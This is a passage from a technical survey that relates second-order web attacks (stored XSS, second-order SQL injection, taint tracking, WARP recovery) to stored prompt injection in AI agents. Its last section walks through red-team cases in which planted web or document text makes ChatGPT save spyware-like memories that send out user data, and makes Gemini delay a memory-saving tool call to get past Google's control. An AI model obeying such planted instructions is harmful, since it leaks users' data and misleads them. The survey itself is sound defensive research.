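Even recent tools leave a gap for second-order SQL injection. TaintRadar, published in July 2026, links a database write to a later read if they involve the same table, share a column, and both handle unsafe data. It found 30 previously unknown flaws that have since been listed in the public vulnerability catalogue, three of them cross-site scripting. Rizk and colleagues don't claim to cover second-order SQL injection, because their analysis doesn't connect the two stages when the stored text ends up in a new SQL command. TaintRadar would therefore not report the third script in the example as a continuation of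 the first.

Following text through the database also gives people more to review. When Rizk and colleagues turned on the database links for one application, a portal for engineering students, the number of suspected cross-site scripting paths rose from 137 to 4,373. Several paths can lead to the same flaw, so there weren't necessarily thousands of separate problems, but someone still has to sort through the paths.

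### Why safe storage isn't enough

The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which keeps input separate from the command, but it protects only the command it is used for. If Anley's website had used a parameterised query for registration, the database would still have correctly stored the attacker's username exactly as typed. The attack would still have worked, because the password page built its own command by joining pieces of text. To prevent it, the password page would also have to use a parameterised query for the stored username. A developer who uses parameterised queries only for text that arrives directly from users will leave this flaw in place.

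Ollmann advises that every kind of application that reads stored text should apply its own checks, even if another application has already marked the text as safe. A parameterised query, for example, can't stop a browser from running the text as a script on a help-desk screen.

Another option is to check queries as they reach the database. SEPTIC, a system by Medeiros and colleagues, runs inside the database server, where it learns the structure of an application's normal queries and can block a query whose structure has changed. It also inspects text for scripts and similar attacks before the database stores it. Sentinel, an earlier system that Steinhauser and Tůma discuss, learns rules from normal queries and rejects queries that break them.

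These checks don't depend on who the caller is. If stored text changes the structure of a query, the database can block the query even when an innocent employee triggered it. But some attacks don't change the structure. In Anley's example, the altered command still sets the password for one named user, but the name is wrong. Similarly, the scheduled job in the health check example looks like any other job apart from the address.

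### When counting writes does help

One type of second-order attack depends on volume. *Detecting and Exploiting Second Order Denial-of-Service Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Olivo, Dillig and Lin, 2015) describes an attacker who uses a bot to fill a database with junk entries. The server stops responding later, when someone runs an operation that has to process them all.

The researchers define the flaw with two conditions. Let V be the set of entries that a database query returns, and |V| their number. An application is vulnerable if

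1. a bot can control |V|, and
2. the application's worst-case workload grows at least in proportion to |V|.

After researchers added 75,000 junk entries to HotCRP, a system for managing academic conferences, a single request disabled their server for more than an hour. Their analysis of six applications found 37 such flaws and raised 18 false alarms.

Monitors that look for unusual network traffic can miss the planting stage, because each entry is small and the attacker can spread them out. An ordinary rate limit has the same weakness, since a bot restricted to one entry a minute could still create 75,000 entries in about 52 days.

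A limit on the total works better. Olivo and colleagues give the example of a conference website that accepts at most ten papers per author, which caps the work the website may later have to do for that author. A test to keep out bots would also help. The eight flaws in HotCRP depended on only two kinds of database entry, so stopping a bot from planting those entries could block several attacks at once.

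Junk data is much harder to deal with after it has been stored. In one online shop system, researchers registered 40,000 fake customers and subscribed them to a product. Any change to the product's stock then made the shop email all of them, which took the server down for over ten minutes. A member of staff could set this off by updating the stock, without the attacker's involvement. In a conference system, the organiser might try to remove the junk by flagging every submission without a file, but that request would itself trigger the attack.

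### Applying this to agents

Of these methods, Steinhauser and Tůma's substitution is probably the easiest to adapt for testing agents. A tester could replace one retrieved memory with a test instruction, give the agent a normal request and see whether its tool calls change. This takes minutes even if a real attack would take weeks. Like the original method, it would not show whether an attacker could plant the instruction, because the agent might never have saved it. The tester would also need to repeat each test, since a language model can respond differently to the same text.

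Ollmann's listening service could cover the planting stage as well. A tester could email an agent a series of harmless tips, each with its own web address, and wait to see which addresses the agent or its scheduled jobs contact. The address is a good place for an identifier because the health-check attack only works if the agent's summary keeps the address, while the summary might omit an arbitrary identifier placed elsewhere. The tester would learn less about attacks that never contact an outside server, such as a false fact that changes a recommendation.

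The code analyses are harder to apply to agents. Dahse and Holz could match writes with reads because a programmer had specified which column each script used and what happened to its contents. With an agent, the model selects notes and tools during the session. There may be no code connecting a particular note to the scheduler, so a cautious analysis would have to assume that any note the agent can retrieve might influence any tool it can use. Such an analysis would be correct but would produce a warning for almost everything the agent does.

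Storing data in restricted fields, like the numbers in the comment form, could reduce those warnings. A database column that accepts only integers can't carry a script, so the analysis can ignore it. Similarly, if an agent stores a meeting time in a date field instead of a sentence, that field can't hold an instruction. The time could still be wrong, and many useful memories don't fit into fields like these.

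David C argues that agents have no equivalent of a parameterised query. A web developer who finds a second-order flaw can fix the command responsible, but a developer who finds a path from an agent's inbox to its scheduler still needs something outside the model to check what passes along it.

The web research also contains little evidence about catching attacks in progress. Dahse and Holz found 159 flaws, and the later studies found 71 and 37, but these are counts of software mistakes that an attacker could exploit. They don't show how often attackers exploited them, how long the planted text was typically stored before it took effect, or whether the victims' monitoring detected the attacks. Ollmann thought successful attacks were unlikely at the time, partly because attackers preferred methods whose results they could see immediately, but expected such attacks to become more common as the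 easier flaws disappeared.

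## The record of stored cross-site scripting

Stored XSS has been used in a well-documented attack on real users. Just after midnight on 4 October 2005, a 19-year-old who went by Samy put a script in his profile on MySpace, a social network that then had 32 million members. When someone viewed the profile, their browser ran the script, which added Samy to their friends and wrote a line in their own profile calling him their hero, according to TechSpot's *Teenager uses a worm to promote a site*. The script was also a worm, meaning that it copied itself. It saved a copy in the viewer's profile, so other members could catch it there without visiting Samy's page.

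Samy had 200 friend requests eight hours after the worm's release, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*. After thirteen hours he had more than 2,500 new friends and 6,400 more requests. The number of requests had doubled five times in five hours, or about once an hour. At that pace it would pass a million about 20 hours after the release, which roughly fits reports at the time of a million accounts in a day.

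### A million ordinary accounts

Nearly all the accounts that spread the worm belonged to ordinary members with normal histories, using their own computers. The worm made each account send one friend request and edit one profile, which members did all the time. Nothing in those accounts' records would have lowered a score based on them.

A limit on requests wouldn't have helped either. In *Re: myspace hack*, a mailing-list exchange nine days later, Varenhorst (2005) first took the incident for a bot that sent friend requests to one member after another, and mentioned that MySpace now capped daily requests. He then corrected himself and said the cause was XSS. It isn't clear whether MySpace had the cap when the worm spread, but a daily cap stops one account from sending thousands of requests, and the worm needed each account to send only one.

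The requests all went to Samy, so a monitor that counted each member's incoming requests would eventually have flagged him. But after eight hours he had received 200, or one for every 160,000 members, and a popular band might have received as many overnight. The same sentence appearing in thousands of profiles would have been a more distinctive sign, but MySpace would have had to compare the contents of profiles to find it.

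### Browser filters

Browser makers later tried to catch XSS in the visitor's browser. Their filters were designed for reflected XSS, in which the attacker puts a script in a link and the website copies it straight into the page it returns. A filter can therefore compare the browser's request with the website's response and block any script that appears in both.

*Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) points out that this comparison can't stop stored XSS, because the script doesn't have to be in the request. A visitor to Samy's profile requested only the profile's address. Samy had sent the script to MySpace earlier, in a request that the visitor's browser never handled. A monitor that examines one agent session at a time has the same limitation when the adversary acted in an earlier session.

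Some filters instead tried to stop a script from sending stolen data to the attacker's server. Bates and colleagues explain that this fails too, because a website that will store an attacker's script will also store stolen data. The script can save the data to the attacker's account on the same website, and the attacker can collect it later. They found room for at least 400 bytes per attack on Bank of America's website. An agent monitor that looks only for unfamiliar destinations could miss a similar attack if the agent can write to a document that the attacker can read.

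Bates and colleagues improved on existing filters for reflected attacks by waiting until the browser had parsed the page, when the scripts are easy to identify. Of 145 known reflected flaws, 96.5% were of a kind their filter was designed to block. Google turned the filter on by default in Chrome in 2010, under the name XSS Auditor.

Chrome disabled its XSS filter in August 2019 and removed it soon afterwards. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) lists problems including many ways around the filter, legitimate websites that it broke, and leaks of information between websites. Stored XSS wasn't the reason for the removal, since the filter was never meant to stop it, according to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*.

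Several of these problems arose from treating matching text as proof of its origin. An attacker could copy one of a website's own scripts into a link, and the filter would treat the script as if it had come from the link. At first Chrome disabled only the matching script, which let attackers switch off scripts that a page needed. From version 57 it blocked the whole page, but an attacker who could detect the blocking could then guess at text on someone else's page and learn when a guess was right. *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* describes this kind of matching as a coarse approximation of how data flows. Zavrak's detector for agents also infers a link between two tool calls from repeated text, so it may be open to similar tricks.

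Apple kept its version for two more years. Fulgham (2021) wrote in *Intent to Remove* that the work of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

### Filtering and sanitising HTML

A site's first chance to stop a stored script is when the script arrives. MySpace let members decorate their profiles with HTML, the language of web pages, and tried to strip out anything that could run as code. Willison (2005) noted in *Technical explanation of myspace worm* that the worm got through holes in this filtering.

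An input filter has to predict what a browser will do with the text, which is hard because browsers are complicated. Bates and colleagues found that browser filters making similar predictions erred in both directions. Internet Explorer's filter flagged scripts inside text boxes, where they couldn't run, and missed scripts in a character encoding that it didn't decode. If a website filters text only once, on arrival, a later browser may also interpret the stored text differently.

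A sanitiser is a more careful filter that typically parses the HTML, keeps the elements and attributes known to be safe, and discards the rest. A website can run it before saving the text, before displaying it, or both. Wang, Bangert and Kern report in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* that Google's sanitiser removes every script written inside an HTML tag, because it lacks the context to determine whether the script is secure. This doesn't affect a comment with some bold text and a link, but it makes sanitising unsuitable for many features that depend on scripts. Wang and colleagues don't measure the sanitiser's success separately from that of the larger system it belongs to.

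### Escaping for the context

Names, addresses and most comments don't need HTML. A website can store them as the user typed them and escape them when it builds a page, so the browser displays the characters instead of interpreting them.

The right escaping depends on where the text will go. In the body of a page, the website has to neutralise the characters that open an HTML tag. In a link, it also has to check what kind of address the text contains, because some addresses make the browser run code. Inside a script, the rules are different again. A developer can easily apply the wrong rule, and Steinhauser and Tůma's scanner looked for this kind of mismatch.

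Template systems can choose the right escaping for the developer. The developer writes the fixed part of a page and leaves gaps for the variable text, and the system escapes the text in each gap according to its context. In the strict version that Google requires, developers can't turn this off. The system treats text the same way regardless of who wrote it or how long ago.

### Content Security Policy

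Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second line of defence for when a script gets into a page anyway. The website sends rules with each page, including which scripts may run, and the browser enforces them. A traditional policy lists trusted hosts and forbids scripts written directly into the page.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) examined how well this worked, using a Google search index of about 100 billion pages. It checked automatically whether an attacker who could insert HTML into a page could still run a script.

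| Policies | Number | Share that an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies meant to stop XSS | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Policies with no inherently unsafe script setting | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Of the policies meant to stop XSS, 87.63% failed because they allowed scripts written directly into the page. Websites probably allowed these scripts because many would have had to rewrite a lot of their own code to do without them.

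Stricter policies usually failed because of the hosts they trusted. A host can serve thousands of files, and an attacker needs only one that they can use to run their own script. Of the 15 most commonly trusted hosts, 14 let an attacker bypass the policy, although two of them did so only if the policy had another weak setting. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and 94.8% of policies of that length could be bypassed. Roth, Barron and colleagues traced the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains through the Internet Archive and found that some lists that looked secure included expired or mistyped domains, which an attacker could register.

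Weichselbaum and colleagues recommend trusting individual scripts instead of hosts. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a random value, called a nonce, and attaches it to the scripts that belong there. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce. This works especially well against stored XSS, because a script planted in March can't contain a nonce the server generates in April.

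Google had already tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Its list of trusted locations needed five major changes in 2015 and grew to 15 long entries, at least one of them unsafe. After the switch to nonces, the policy needed no changes up to the time of the paper. An attacker can still get past nonces if the website inserts the attacker's text into a script that already has a nonce, or if a trusted script loads another script from an address the attacker controls.

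### Trusted Types

Developers can also prevent these flaws by making it impossible to write the vulnerable code. Wang and colleagues describe how Google did this for DOM-based XSS, in which a page's own scripts pass untrusted text to a browser function that can run it as code. The text may come from the current web address or a database.

Google's compiler, which checks and converts developers' code before release, rejects direct use of these dangerous functions. Developers have to use safe versions, which don't accept ordinary text. They accept only special types of value, such as "SafeHtml", and a developer can create one in four ways:

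- by writing the text in the program itself, where an attacker can't change it,
- by passing the text through a sanitiser,
- by using a strict template, or
- by getting a security expert to approve an exception.

Text read from storage is ordinary text, so the safe functions reject it until the developer has converted it in an approved way. The compiler therefore doesn't need to trace text through a database, which was the hard part of Dahse and Holz's analysis.

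In one large Google product, outsiders reported 10 DOM-based XSS flaws in the year before the team adopted the system, 2 during the year of adoption and 1 in the year after. These are small numbers from a single product, with no comparison group. But DOM-based XSS also fell as a share of serious reports across the company, and a growing share of the remaining flaws came from old code that didn't use the safe functions.

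The approach took little staff time for a company of Google's size. Security experts had to review fewer than 0.1% of JavaScript changes, and Google told the US standards agency NIST that about a dozen full-time security engineers could cover more than ten thousand developers.

Trusted Types is a browser feature that applies the same rule while a page is running. A website turns it on through its CSP, and the browser's dangerous functions then reject ordinary text. This also covers code that Google's compiler never checked, such as a script from another company. The figures above come from the compiler checks, so they don't measure how much protection Trusted Types adds.

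### What a violation report adds

Most of these defences prevent attacks without detecting them. If a template escapes a planted script, the visitor sees some odd text and the website's owner may never find out about the attempt. CSP and Trusted Types can also monitor, because the browser can report violations to an address the owner chooses.

| Defence | When it acts | Prevention or monitoring |
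|---|---|---|
| Input filter | When text arrives | Prevention |
| Sanitiser | Before storage or display | Prevention |
| Escaping | When the website builds a page | Prevention |
| Compiler checks | Before the code goes live | Prevention |
| CSP or Trusted Types, enforced | When a script is about to run or text reaches a dangerous function | Both |
| CSP or Trusted Types, report-only | At the same points, without blocking | Monitoring |

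A Content Security Policy (CSP) violation report typically identifies the page, the rule the script broke and where the script came from. Weichselbaum's *CSP Is Dead, Long Live Strict CSP!* lists detecting exploitation as a goal of CSP.

CSP didn't exist in 2005, but suppose MySpace had been able to use it to forbid scripts in profiles. The first visitor to Samy's page would have been a trusted member doing nothing unusual, so a caller score would not have helped. The visitor's browser would have blocked the script and reported the address of Samy's profile. MySpace could then have found the script and the account it was in after one visit instead of thousands.

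Finding the attacker wouldn't always be so easy. A page may combine text from many users, and the report doesn't show who wrote the offending part or when they saved it. If the policy had been in report-only mode, the worm would still have spread, and later reports would have pointed to the profiles of victims, so the earliest reports would have been the most useful.

Reports also include false alarms and miss some attacks. A website's own scripts can break its policy, and finding them is one of the main uses of report-only mode. A script that the policy allows doesn't produce a report. Because 87.63% of XSS policies permitted scripts written directly into a page, a stored script inserted that way would have gone unreported under those policies.

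### How common XSS remains

XSS is still the most prominent software weakness in the public records, two decades after the Samy worm. It ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, as it had the year before. Helme's *XSS ranked 1 top threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA* shows it in first or second place in every list since 2019, and in first place so far in 2026. CIRCL's public vulnerability database had 68,643 records that referred to XSS in mid-2026.

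MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of new XSS records rose by more than 3,000 in the 2025 ranking. Part of the increase reflects better labelling and more vulnerability records overall, so it doesn't show that the average website became less safe. The XSS category also includes kinds other than stored XSS.

Few XSS flaws are known to have been used in real attacks. According to figures that Joe (2025) posted to a mailing list, the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited included only 7 of the XSS flaws in the 2025 ranking, compared with 20 flaws of a type that lets attackers run operating-system commands. XSS may be less useful to serious attackers, but the catalogue can't include flaws whose exploitation nobody noticed.

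Google's results suggest that the main obstacle is adoption. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, came to a similar view in an August 2026 review of recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws. The agency blames organisational culture and slow adoption of secure design, not a lack of technical solutions, according to Zorz (2026) in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*. Old code is harder to fix. Hannousse, Yahiouche and Nait-Hamoud (2022) reviewed 147 studies in *Twenty-Two Years Since Revealing Cross-Site Scripting Attacks* and found few methods for repairing vulnerable programs.

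### A sink with a formal grammar

The successful defences rely on the formal rules browsers follow to decide which parts of a page are code. Wang and colleagues listed most of the dangerous functions by reading the published specifications. A function belongs on the list if and only if the browser will run its input as JavaScript.

A customer's name shouldn't contain any script, so the website can treat a script that displays a greeting the same as one that steals a password. The defender therefore doesn't have to judge what an attacker intended. An older name for XSS in MITRE's catalogue, "Failure to Preserve Web Page Structure", describes the problem without mentioning malice.

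Even on the web, the task becomes harder when some outside scripts are legitimate. Google's sanitiser isn't designed to pick out the harmless ones, and Google's compiler leaves unusual cases to a human expert. A nonce shows that the website marked a script as approved, but not that the script is safe.

A language model has no such rules, so no parser can pick out the words in the health-check tip that will affect what the agent does later. Attaching a nonce to the owner's instructions wouldn't help, because the model would still read text without one.

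The agent's tool calls do have a formal structure, however. A scheduled job has a field for the address that receives its reports, and a developer could apply Google's rule to that field, much as Maloyan and Namiot's defence does by requiring the owner's approval. The rule would help much less with a tool whose main input is prose. If a planted note leads an agent to recommend the wrong supplier in an email, the recipient's address may be correct and the body will still be valid text.

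## Web systems that tracked data through storage and repaired damage afterwards

Escaping treats stored text the same way regardless of who wrote it. A website can treat a stranger's text differently from its owner's only if it records where the text came from and keeps that record as long as it stores the text. Around 2010, researchers built two systems that did this, RESIN and DBTaint. A third, WARP, undid the damage from an attack weeks later while preserving what honest users had done in the meantime.

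### A label that stays with the text

*Improving Application Security with Data Flow Assertions* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes RESIN, a modified version of the software that runs programs in PHP or Python, two languages common on web servers. A programmer attaches a policy object to a piece of data. The object contains a small piece of code and information about where the data may go. RESIN copies the policy whenever the program copies the data. Before data leaves the program, such as through a browser connection or an outgoing email, a filter object runs the policy's check.

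RESIN's PHP version tracks each character separately, so if a website puts its own heading above a visitor's comment, only the comment carries the visitor's policy.

When an application stores data, RESIN also saves the data's policy. For text in a file, it writes the policy into the file's attributes, which the operating system keeps alongside the contents. For a database, it adds a policy column for every data column and rewrites the application's queries to fill and read the extra columns. If a visitor posts a comment containing a script and someone else opens the page three weeks later, the comment still has its policy attached.

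| Step | What the website does | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Receives the comment | The programmer's code marks every character as untrusted |
| Write | Escapes the comment for the database and saves it | RESIN saves the mark in the policy column |
| Read | Fetches the comment for the second visitor | RESIN puts the mark back on the text |
| Output | Puts the comment in the page, forgetting to escape it for HTML | The filter finds untrusted characters without a mark for HTML escaping, and stops the page |

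If the website had escaped the comment for HTML, the escaping function would have added the missing mark and the website would have sent the page. Escaping for the database adds a different mark, so it can't substitute for HTML escaping.

The check does not depend on the second visitor, and a dwell time of three weeks is no harder to handle than one of three seconds. RESIN saves a policy's name and data but not its code, so a programmer can tighten a rule in April and have it apply to comments from March, as long as those comments were marked in March.

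### What RESIN stopped

Yip and colleagues wrote rules for existing applications, each 6 to 32 lines of code long. The rules stopped 22 flaws. Fourteen of these were already public, so the researchers could have written the rules to fit them. The other eight were new, which is better evidence that a rule can stop a flaw its author doesn't know about.

| Application | What the rule prevents | Lines of code | Flaws stopped | Of which new |
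|---|---|---|---|---|
| phpBB, a web forum | Cross-site scripting | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| phpBB | Reading messages without permission | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Five PHP applications | Running code that an attacker uploaded | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| MIT's graduate admissions system | SQL injection | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| HotCRP | Showing a password to the wrong person | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The results don't separate stored scripts from reflected ones, but the uploaded code is clearly a stored attack, since the attacker first puts a file on the server and later gets the server to run it. To block this attack, whoever installs the application marks its own files as approved, and the server refuses to run any code without that mark, so it doesn't need to look for bad files.

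In one of the phpBB flaws, the forum looked up internet registration records on outside servers and displayed them without escaping them, so an attacker could put a script in a record and wait for the forum to display it. The 22-line rule caught this because it marked all outside input as untrusted, not just what users typed into the forum. An agent that reads email and web pages would need a similarly broad rule.

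With RESIN, HotCRP took 88 milliseconds to generate a page instead of 66, a 33% increase in processor time. Database queries slowed much more. Reading ten values took 832 microseconds with policies attached, compared with 134 in ordinary PHP, but queries were a small part of the work of building a page. Yip and colleagues estimated that RESIN would have raised the processor load from about 14% to 19% in the last half hour before a 2007 conference deadline.

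### Putting the label in the database

When Davis and Chen published *DBTaint* (2010), most taint tracking followed data within a single program. Such a program has to treat everything it reads from a database as trusted or everything as untrusted. DBTaint avoids this by storing a taint bit beside each value, so an untainted 5 becomes the pair (5, 0) and a tainted 5 becomes (5, 1). It rewrites queries on their way to the database, so the application's programmers don't have to change their code.

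The database can then calculate the taint of a result, so a sum is tainted if either number is. But if tainted data only determines which rows a query returns, the rows keep their own marks, so an attacker could influence the selection without their marks showing it.

DBTaint slowed down Request Tracker, a support ticket system, by 12.8% and JForum, a discussion forum, by 8.5%. It leaves blocking to the application. Davis and Chen present it as tracking between applications, but they count the database as one of them. Each test used one web application and its database, so they didn't show a mark passing from one web application to another, although the design should allow it.

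The bits also gave an overview of what was in storage. In Request Tracker, ticket subjects were always tainted and ticket types never were. A few columns held both tainted and untainted values, usually because users could replace a default value with their own. A mixed column can also be a sign that a program cleans its input in some places but not others, although Davis and Chen found no such mistake in Request Tracker.

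### How labels get lost

Ordinary conversions can remove taint labels from data. In Request Tracker, a function that converted text between character encodings erased the taint from all user input before it reached the database, and Davis and Chen had to repair the function. In JForum, taint disappeared when the program turned a string into a list of characters and back. So many labels were missing that the columns could not be analyzed meaningfully.

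Values that a program derives from untrusted text are harder to track. RESIN tracks data that is copied, but not data that only influences other values. If a program reads a stranger's message and uses it to choose between two prewritten replies, RESIN doesn't mark the reply. Tracking influence as well tends to spread marks over everything. *Dynamic Taint Tracking in Managed Runtimes* (Livshits, 2012) reports that Netscape had this problem, and that it removed taint support from its browser's JavaScript in 1996.

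When RESIN combines several values into one, such as a checksum, a policy can follow either of two rules. The result should carry a mark for untrusted data if any input had it, but a mark for authentic data only if every input had it.

RESIN also can't follow data outside the programs it runs. If a separate maintenance script added a comment directly to the database, nothing would fill in the policy column. RESIN's standard filters let unmarked data through, so they would treat the comment as safe. The rule for uploaded code refuses unmarked data instead, but then someone has to approve everything legitimate.

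### Few people used it

By 2012 taint tracking was little used outside universities, and Livshits knew of only one recent commercial product that included it. He thought this was partly because of the overhead and partly because it was hard to deploy. To deploy it, someone has to list every source, sink and function that makes data safe. One tool's list had 27 sources, 77 sinks and 7 such functions. A tool will miss attacks if a source is left off the list, and will give too many warnings if the list has too many sources.

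Overhead can't fully explain the lack of adoption. *Taint support for PHP* (2008) proposed building taint tracking into the language with an overhead of only 0.5% to 1.5%. The proposal remains an inactive draft, although an optional extension came later. It would have marked everything from a database as tainted by default, without recording who had written it.

Ruby, another language popular with web developers, had taint tracking but removed it. In *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*, a proposal from 2019, Naruse wrote that "no one use the mechanism" any more. A widely used library for handling web requests didn't mark its input as tainted, so there was nothing to track. The feature had also caused security flaws and took a lot of work to maintain. One programmer admitted to using the taint mark for an unrelated purpose, to record which objects had changed.

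Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system, was one exception. Its developers turned on Perl's taint mode in the early 2000s. But the plan in *Need to enable taint mode*, by bbaetz, was to begin by removing the taint from everything that came out of the database, because keeping it might be more difficult. This would have helped against direct injection, but a stored attack would have come back from the database untainted.

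### Repairing the damage afterwards

*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (2011), by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, describes WARP, a system that finds an attack and undoes its effects afterwards instead of trying to stop it as it happens. When developers release a security patch, an administrator uses WARP to apply it retroactively, and WARP works out what the website would contain if the patch had always been there.

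This requires a detailed log. WARP records each request and response, the program files that handled it, and every database query with its result. A browser extension records what users click and type. The database keeps old versions of each row, with the start and end of the period when each version was current. To return a row to time T, WARP deletes the versions with

start ≥ T

and makes the latest remaining version current again.

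In one of the tests, an attacker saves a script in a wiki page. When a victim opens the page, the script makes their browser add text to a second page that the attacker has no permission to edit. The server receives an ordinary edit from a legitimate user. After the patch comes out, WARP goes through the following steps:

1. It finds the past requests that used the faulty program file and runs them again with the patch.
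2. Most give the same result as before, so WARP leaves everything that followed from them alone. The attacker's request gives a different result, because the patched program makes the script harmless, and WARP replaces the stored page.
3. It finds later queries that may have read the changed data and runs those again, which leads to the victim's visit.
4. It opens the repaired page in a copy of the victim's browser and repeats their clicks and typing. The script is gone, so the copy never sends the harmful edit, and WARP removes that edit from the second page.

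The administrator doesn't need to know who the attacker was or whether there was an attack, because any request that gives a different result with the patch may have been an attack. WARP starts from the flaw and follows its effects forward, whereas an investigator who starts from the harm might have to consider 15,000 stored items, as in the earlier example.

### What WARP recovered, and what it cost

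Chandra and colleagues tested WARP on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, with five kinds of attack and one administrator's mistake. WARP repaired the damage from all six. In the stored attack, none of the 100 users had to resolve a conflict between their own edits and the repair.

| Attack | Users | Page visits run again | Queries run again | Original server time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
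| Stored script | 100 | 14 of 1,007 | 293 of 24,740 | 179 s | 17 s |
| Stored script | 5,000 | 32 of 50,007 | 733 of 1,222,652 | 8,842 s | 57 s |
| Reflected script, victims late in the log | 100 | 14 of 1,011 | 258 of 24,746 | 180 s | 18 s |
| Reflected script, victims early in the log | 100 | 14 of 1,011 | 1,800 of 24,741 | 178 s | 67 s |
| Forged login | 100 | 1,005 of 1,005 | 19,799 of 24,578 | 175 s | 1,645 s |

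WARP's repairs took much less time than the original activity when the damage was contained, even with 5,000 users. They took longer when victims visited early, because more of the later activity had used the affected data. In the forged login attack, the patch changed how everyone logged in, so WARP had to repeat every visit, and the repair took nine times as long as the original activity.

WARP could usually keep an honest user's work if the attacker had only added to a page. In a separate test with eight victims, it merged all of their edits into the repaired pages after this kind of attack. When the attack overwrote the pages completely, all eight had to resolve the conflicts themselves, because their edits no longer made sense without the attacker's text.

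During normal operation with WARP, MediaWiki served 24% fewer page visits per second when people were reading and 27% fewer when they were editing. The log grew by 2 to 3.2 GB a day under constant full load, so a one-terabyte disk would hold about a year of it. WARP can't repair an attack that began before its log does, so the length of the log limits the dwell time it can handle. A year is far longer than the 30 days that OpenClaw's audit log covers, but WARP's log is also more sensitive because it can include passwords that users typed.

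WARP can't take back information that an attacker has already seen. It also assumes that people would have acted the same way on the repaired page. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a bank that showed a customer a balance of $1,000 instead of the correct $2,000. WARP would replay the customer's clicks without raising a conflict, even though the customer might have made a different decision. A programmer can add a check for cases like this.

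### What changes with a language model

RESIN and DBTaint rely on data keeping its identity as a program moves it around. An agent's summary of an email breaks that connection, because the model generates new text instead of copying the old characters. The cautious solution is to treat the summary as untrusted if anything in the model's context was. But suppose 10% of an agent's stored items are untrusted and each session loads eight of them at random. The share of sessions with at least one untrusted item is

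1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

Everything the agent saves in those sessions would become untrusted too, so the share would keep rising. Netscape had this problem, and methods that track provenance for agents have to avoid it.

WARP relies on re-running past computation, and it handles random numbers and the time of day by recording the original values and reusing them. An operator could likewise record a model's output and reuse it for every session whose context hasn't changed, which would probably be most of them. But removing a planted note changes the context of the sessions that need repair, so the model has to generate new output for those, and that output may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the attack.

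WARP can tolerate some unpredictability in a program. The repaired website will still be free of the attack's effects, but it may differ from the original in other ways, and WARP may have to repeat more work. In the 5,000-user test, MediaWiki's page caching caused some of this extra repetition. When an agent's session is rerun, it may save a slightly different note, which changes the context of every later session that loads it.

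If nobody can fully fix prompt injection, there is also no patch to apply. WARP can instead cancel a single past action, which is how Chandra and colleagues undid the administrator's mistake. The owner in the health-check example could cancel the session that saved the tip, which would also cancel the scheduled job. But the owner would first have to identify that session, and the attacker would still have any reports the job had already sent.

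## Cases and field observations from deployed AI products

The health check is an invented scenario, but since 2024 researchers have carried out similar attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and the agent platforms of Amazon and ServiceNow, playing both the attacker and the victim. There is much less evidence of outsiders using stored injection on real people. The clearest evidence comes from Microsoft, which found ordinary companies trying to plant recommendations for themselves in people's AI assistants.

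### ChatGPT's memory, 2024

Soon after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature, security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a web page could write to it. His Embrace The Red blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the full attack. A user asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted document or web page, and text in it leads ChatGPT to save an instruction in memory. ChatGPT includes its memories in every new conversation, so starting one triggers the attack. From then on, the macOS app sends everything the user types, and every reply, to the attacker's server by requesting an invisible image from it.

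Rehberger had reported the image channel in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. OpenAI added a check on outgoing addresses that December, but only to the web version. The macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same flaw. In May 2024 he reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security one. In June he sent a demonstration that combined the two flaws, and in September OpenAI fixed the macOS app.

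The fix stopped attackers from sending data out through images, but a web page could still get ChatGPT to save a memory of the attacker's choosing. The fix doesn't prevent attacks that only mislead the user, with a false fact or a bad recommendation, because those don't need to send any data out.

Rehberger doesn't describe any monitor that detected the attack. He advises users to review their saved memories regularly, which works if they recognise an entry they didn't ask for.

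### Gemini's memory, 2025

Google had a control at the stage when an attacker tries to plant a memory. Gemini generally wouldn't use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this control by making Gemini delay the tool call until later.

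In Rehberger's demonstration, a user uploads a document containing a false age for the user and asks Gemini for a summary. Gemini doesn't save the age at that point, but the document influences the summary so that an ordinary reply from the user will trigger the save. When the user replies, Gemini treats the save as something the user has asked for. Rehberger then asked Gemini for his age, and it gave the false one.

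The delay lasts only one turn and comes before the text reaches memory, so it isn't a dwell time in the usual sense. But it defeats Google's control just as a delay of weeks defeats a session monitor. The control depended on what Gemini was processing at the time of the save, which by then was a message from the user.

Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool once untrusted content has entered a chat. Gemini did display a notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the list of saved information, so an attentive user could have caught the attack as it happened.

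Google rated the problem low in both likelihood and impact but left open the possibility of a fix. It had responded to earlier attacks on Gemini by restricting the links Gemini could display. According to Techzine, Google then took no further steps against delayed invocation itself because there was no longer a known way to get the data out.

### Support tickets, 2025

A support ticket is a convenient place to plant text, because companies invite strangers to write tickets and employees have to read them. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported a flaw in a sample program from Anthropic that connects agents to an SQLite database. The program built SQL commands by joining pieces of text, the same mistake as on the password page in Anley's example.

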